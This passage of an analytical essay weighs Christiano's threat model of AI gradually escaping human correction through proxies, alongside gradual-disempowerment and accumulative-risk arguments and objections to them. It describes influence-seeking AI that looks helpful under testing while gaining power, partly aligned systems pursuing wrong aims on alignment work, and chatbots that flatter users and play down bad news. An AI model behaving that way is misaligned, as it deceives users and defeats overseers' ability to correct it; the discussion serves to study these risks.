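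Christiano expects people to move up this table as the systems' methods become harder to understand, but Rohin Shah expects AI to help them move down it. Shah wrote that Christiano seems to assume in Part I that human reasoning will stay as powerful as it is now, whereas people could use AI systems to improve it. He therefore somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default.

Shah and Clarke also discussed whether AI makes manipulation harder to catch. Clarke argued that machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, whereas people can usually find out what goes on inside a human institution, which is how they caught officers falsifying figures under CompStat. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a model more easily than a brain, so replacing individual workers with AI should make little difference. But he accepted that a single system that replaced a whole institution would probably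 be harder to understand than the institution was. Another participant pointed out that a newspaper editor can at least say why an article is on the front page, and that it is harder to learn why Facebook showed someone a post. Clarke added that institutions made up of AI systems might be organised quite differently from human ones. For instance, a human organisation trains junior staff and promotes them as they earn trust, but an AI chief executive could copy itself into every junior post.

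In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI is unlikely to stay for long in a halfway state, aligned well enough to be useful but badly enough to mislead everyone. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and largely reverse harms such as Facebook's maximisation of clicks. But if they have already lost the power to reverse such harms, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Davidson similarly argues that millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, might work on alignment for years during the slow decline. If they made some progress, the resulting better-aligned systems would make more.

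The commenter SoerenMind replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, as they do elsewhere. People could safely rely on the systems' solutions if they could check them, but if people could check work that difficult, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. The reply is a little too strong, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, though nobody knows whether this holds for alignment.

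Shulman's argument also assumes that whoever controls the AI wants to undo the harm. Facebook's managers could have reduced the boost across all subjects for posts that were likely to spread, but they were reluctant to. With better AI, Facebook might have learned more about what the ranking was doing, but it would not have become less interested in engagement. So the argument is stronger when the harm is a technical failure than when somebody benefits from it.

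No existing product shows efforts to correct problems coming to depend on proxies in the way Christiano describes. The closest case is Facebook, which used "meaningful social interactions" as a reason to refuse a safeguard, but people could understand and criticise that decision.

### Why the loss might last

People who lose the ability to correct the proxies might later regain it. Clarke observed that Part I does not explain why the bad state would persist, and proposed the five routes to lock-in as an explanation. Christiano explains it only briefly in the post. He argues that states that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily, and that popular movements for reform will not know what to change. He adds that most people may never agree at any one time that something has gone wrong, since they really will be getting richer for a while.

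Christiano later gave a different reason. In a passage that another user quotes beneath the post, he writes that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". The argument then depends mainly on Part II, where he suggests that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would look helpful in any test that rewarded looking helpful. To remove them, people would need to understand the systems better than the systems understood their overseers.

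On this view, Part I describes how people might come to depend on systems they don't understand, and only the influence-seeking systems in Part II make that dependence permanent. Someone can accept the evidence about feeds and flattering chatbots and still reject Christiano's conclusion, because none of those products sought influence for itself.

Some evidence also suggests that institutions can recover after a change in how they judge their staff. The Becker Friedman Institute describes research by the economist Canice Prendergast on police officers who responded to stricter oversight by patrolling without intervening, which he calls "drive and wave". When the oversight was reversed in late 2002, arrest rates rose immediately. The overall rate was back at its 1998 level by 2006, though the rate for serious crimes such as burglary and assault regained only half of what it had lost. The officers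 still knew how to make arrests. A force that had replaced its officers with an automated system would not have staff with that knowledge, so the example supports recovery mainly where people still do the work.

### If AI improves too quickly for slow harm

Several forecasters predicted in late 2026 that AI would surpass human experts within a few years, though others expected it to take much longer. If the shorter forecasts are right, harms that take years to build up may matter little, because faster changes will overtake them. A feed that slowly makes its users less patient would be a minor concern if AI were about to replace most human work.

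Christiano accepted much of this as early as 2019. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration in technology. He conceded in the comments that the period described in Part I "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and suggested it might last about a year. He had focused on that period because he thought it was the last chance to prevent the outcome.

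In the interview with Filan, he put the chance that AI would greatly speed up most human work at 5–10% within ten years, about 25% within twenty and about 50% within forty. He was more confident about the next stage, and expected AI to make human labour obsolete one to five years after it had doubled human productivity. One reason was that the cost of running a given AI system halves roughly every year. If AI systems did as much work as all of humanity, the same money would buy eight times as much work three years later. By late 2026, many forecasts put the initial speed-up much sooner than he had, which makes the objection from speed more pressing.

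Yet a great deal of optimisation can happen in a few years. Christiano expects AI systems to think and act so much in that time that, from their point of view, it will be a long time. Losing a skill or becoming attached to a companion would still take months or years, because these depend on human biology and habit, but processes that depend on machines testing one strategy after another could finish in weeks.

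Rapid progress also makes slow harm harder to detect. Suppose a company replaces its model every six months, and the harm from each model takes two years to show up in a holdout. By the time the company learns what the first model did, it will have launched four more. The result will also be about a product nobody uses any longer, so managers may reasonably doubt that it still applies.

Davidson suggests that if the decline is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then, with powerful AI to help them. Critics can also argue that if the decline is fast, there is no time for slow harm. Neither objection covers the case in which decisions come quickly but evidence comes slowly, which is already normal for platforms, as Facebook's integrity holdout showed.

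Speed therefore weakens the prediction of a long, gentle decline more than it weakens the claim that people might lose control through proxies. It also affects which risks deserve attention first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to such arguments, notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that other disasters could come earlier and be more dramatic. He thinks the gradual kind still matters because it could defeat a society that had survived the others.

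### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on measurement. They start from the premise that the economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned with what people want. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also unintentionally, because the systems can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers.

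If AI does the work more cheaply, this second kind of influence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. Suppose the economy triples from 100 to 300 while the share going to wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages fall from 60 to 30, even though the economy looks extremely successful. People could still live well from investments or state support, but they would be *relatively* disempowered, with more wealth and less influence. If they were *absolutely* disempowered, they would struggle to afford food or land because AI systems could put the same resources to more profitable use.

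The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. Using one system to repair another, such as government to repair the economy, can therefore make matters worse. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it frees people from depending on employers but makes them entirely dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

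Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen even if each AI system does what its operator asks, no system seeks power, and no measure is wrong in the way recorded crime is. Companies and governments would hand over decisions to AI because they would lose to competitors if they refused. The argument still includes a version of Christiano's point about optimisation, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow existing incentives, including harmful ones, more effectively.

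Davidson finds the argument that everyone would lose power unconvincing unless AI is misaligned. People own the capital, so income that no longer goes to workers will go to owners, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves at more than 50%. A few owners and officials would probably end up with most of the power, which Davidson considers a serious but different danger. He guesses that a world in which AI is technically aligned and everyone loses power anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and he thinks they could probably agree to stop if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose everything.

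Davidson then tries to construct the most plausible version of the story, and it looks much like the evidence on chatbots. In it, hundreds of firms compete to sell AI products, and most customers prefer assistants that subtly flatter them and play down bad news. A few people insist on truthful assistants, but others dismiss their warnings as attacks on their status. Those few also use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. The scenario requires assistants to stay somewhat misaligned, which Shulman's argument that halfway states are unstable would rule out.

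Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the problem with measures such as AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. These measures would be useful, but they would also be proxies. If a law required people to make a certain proportion of decisions, firms could comply by having someone approve whatever the system recommended.

### Accumulative risk and resistance to it

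The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a still broader claim in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts the usual "decisive" scenarios, in which one event ends human control, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Optimising a proxy could contribute to several of them, but so could deliberate attacks.

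The three arguments overlap less than their shared emphasis on slow change suggests.

| Premise | Christiano, Part I | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals are easier to pursue | Essential | Dropped | Dropped |
| Machine learning widens the gap | Essential | Replaced by AI following existing incentives more effectively | Dropped |
| Society hands over decisions | Essential | Essential | Contributes |
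| Outcomes drift from what people want | Because proxies fail | Because institutions no longer need people | One harm among several |
| Correction fails | It becomes too complex | Each weakened institution weakens the others | Society becomes less resilient |
| The loss is permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a shock |

Evidence about clicks and ratings therefore bears directly on Christiano's argument and only indirectly on the other two. All three arguments include the conjecture that people will at some point be unable to correct the problem.

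Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the versions of this conjecture put forward by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who bargained over AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Christiano, by contrast, told Filan that he expects people not to push back very hard in the cases where things go wrong.

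The history of social media feeds partly supports Jedlička. Lawsuits and investigations followed once enough people believed that social media was harming children, and Meta accepted limits on its products. But this took more than a decade, and parents could observe the harm at home. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance would also face a state with far better surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state could detect unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

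Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government keeps tight control over companies and public debate. Some countries could therefore keep people in charge and serve as an example to the rest. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such countries would fall behind, and that the most powerful economies would be in the states where people had least influence. Who is right depends on how much a country would give up by keeping people in charge, which nobody has yet measured.
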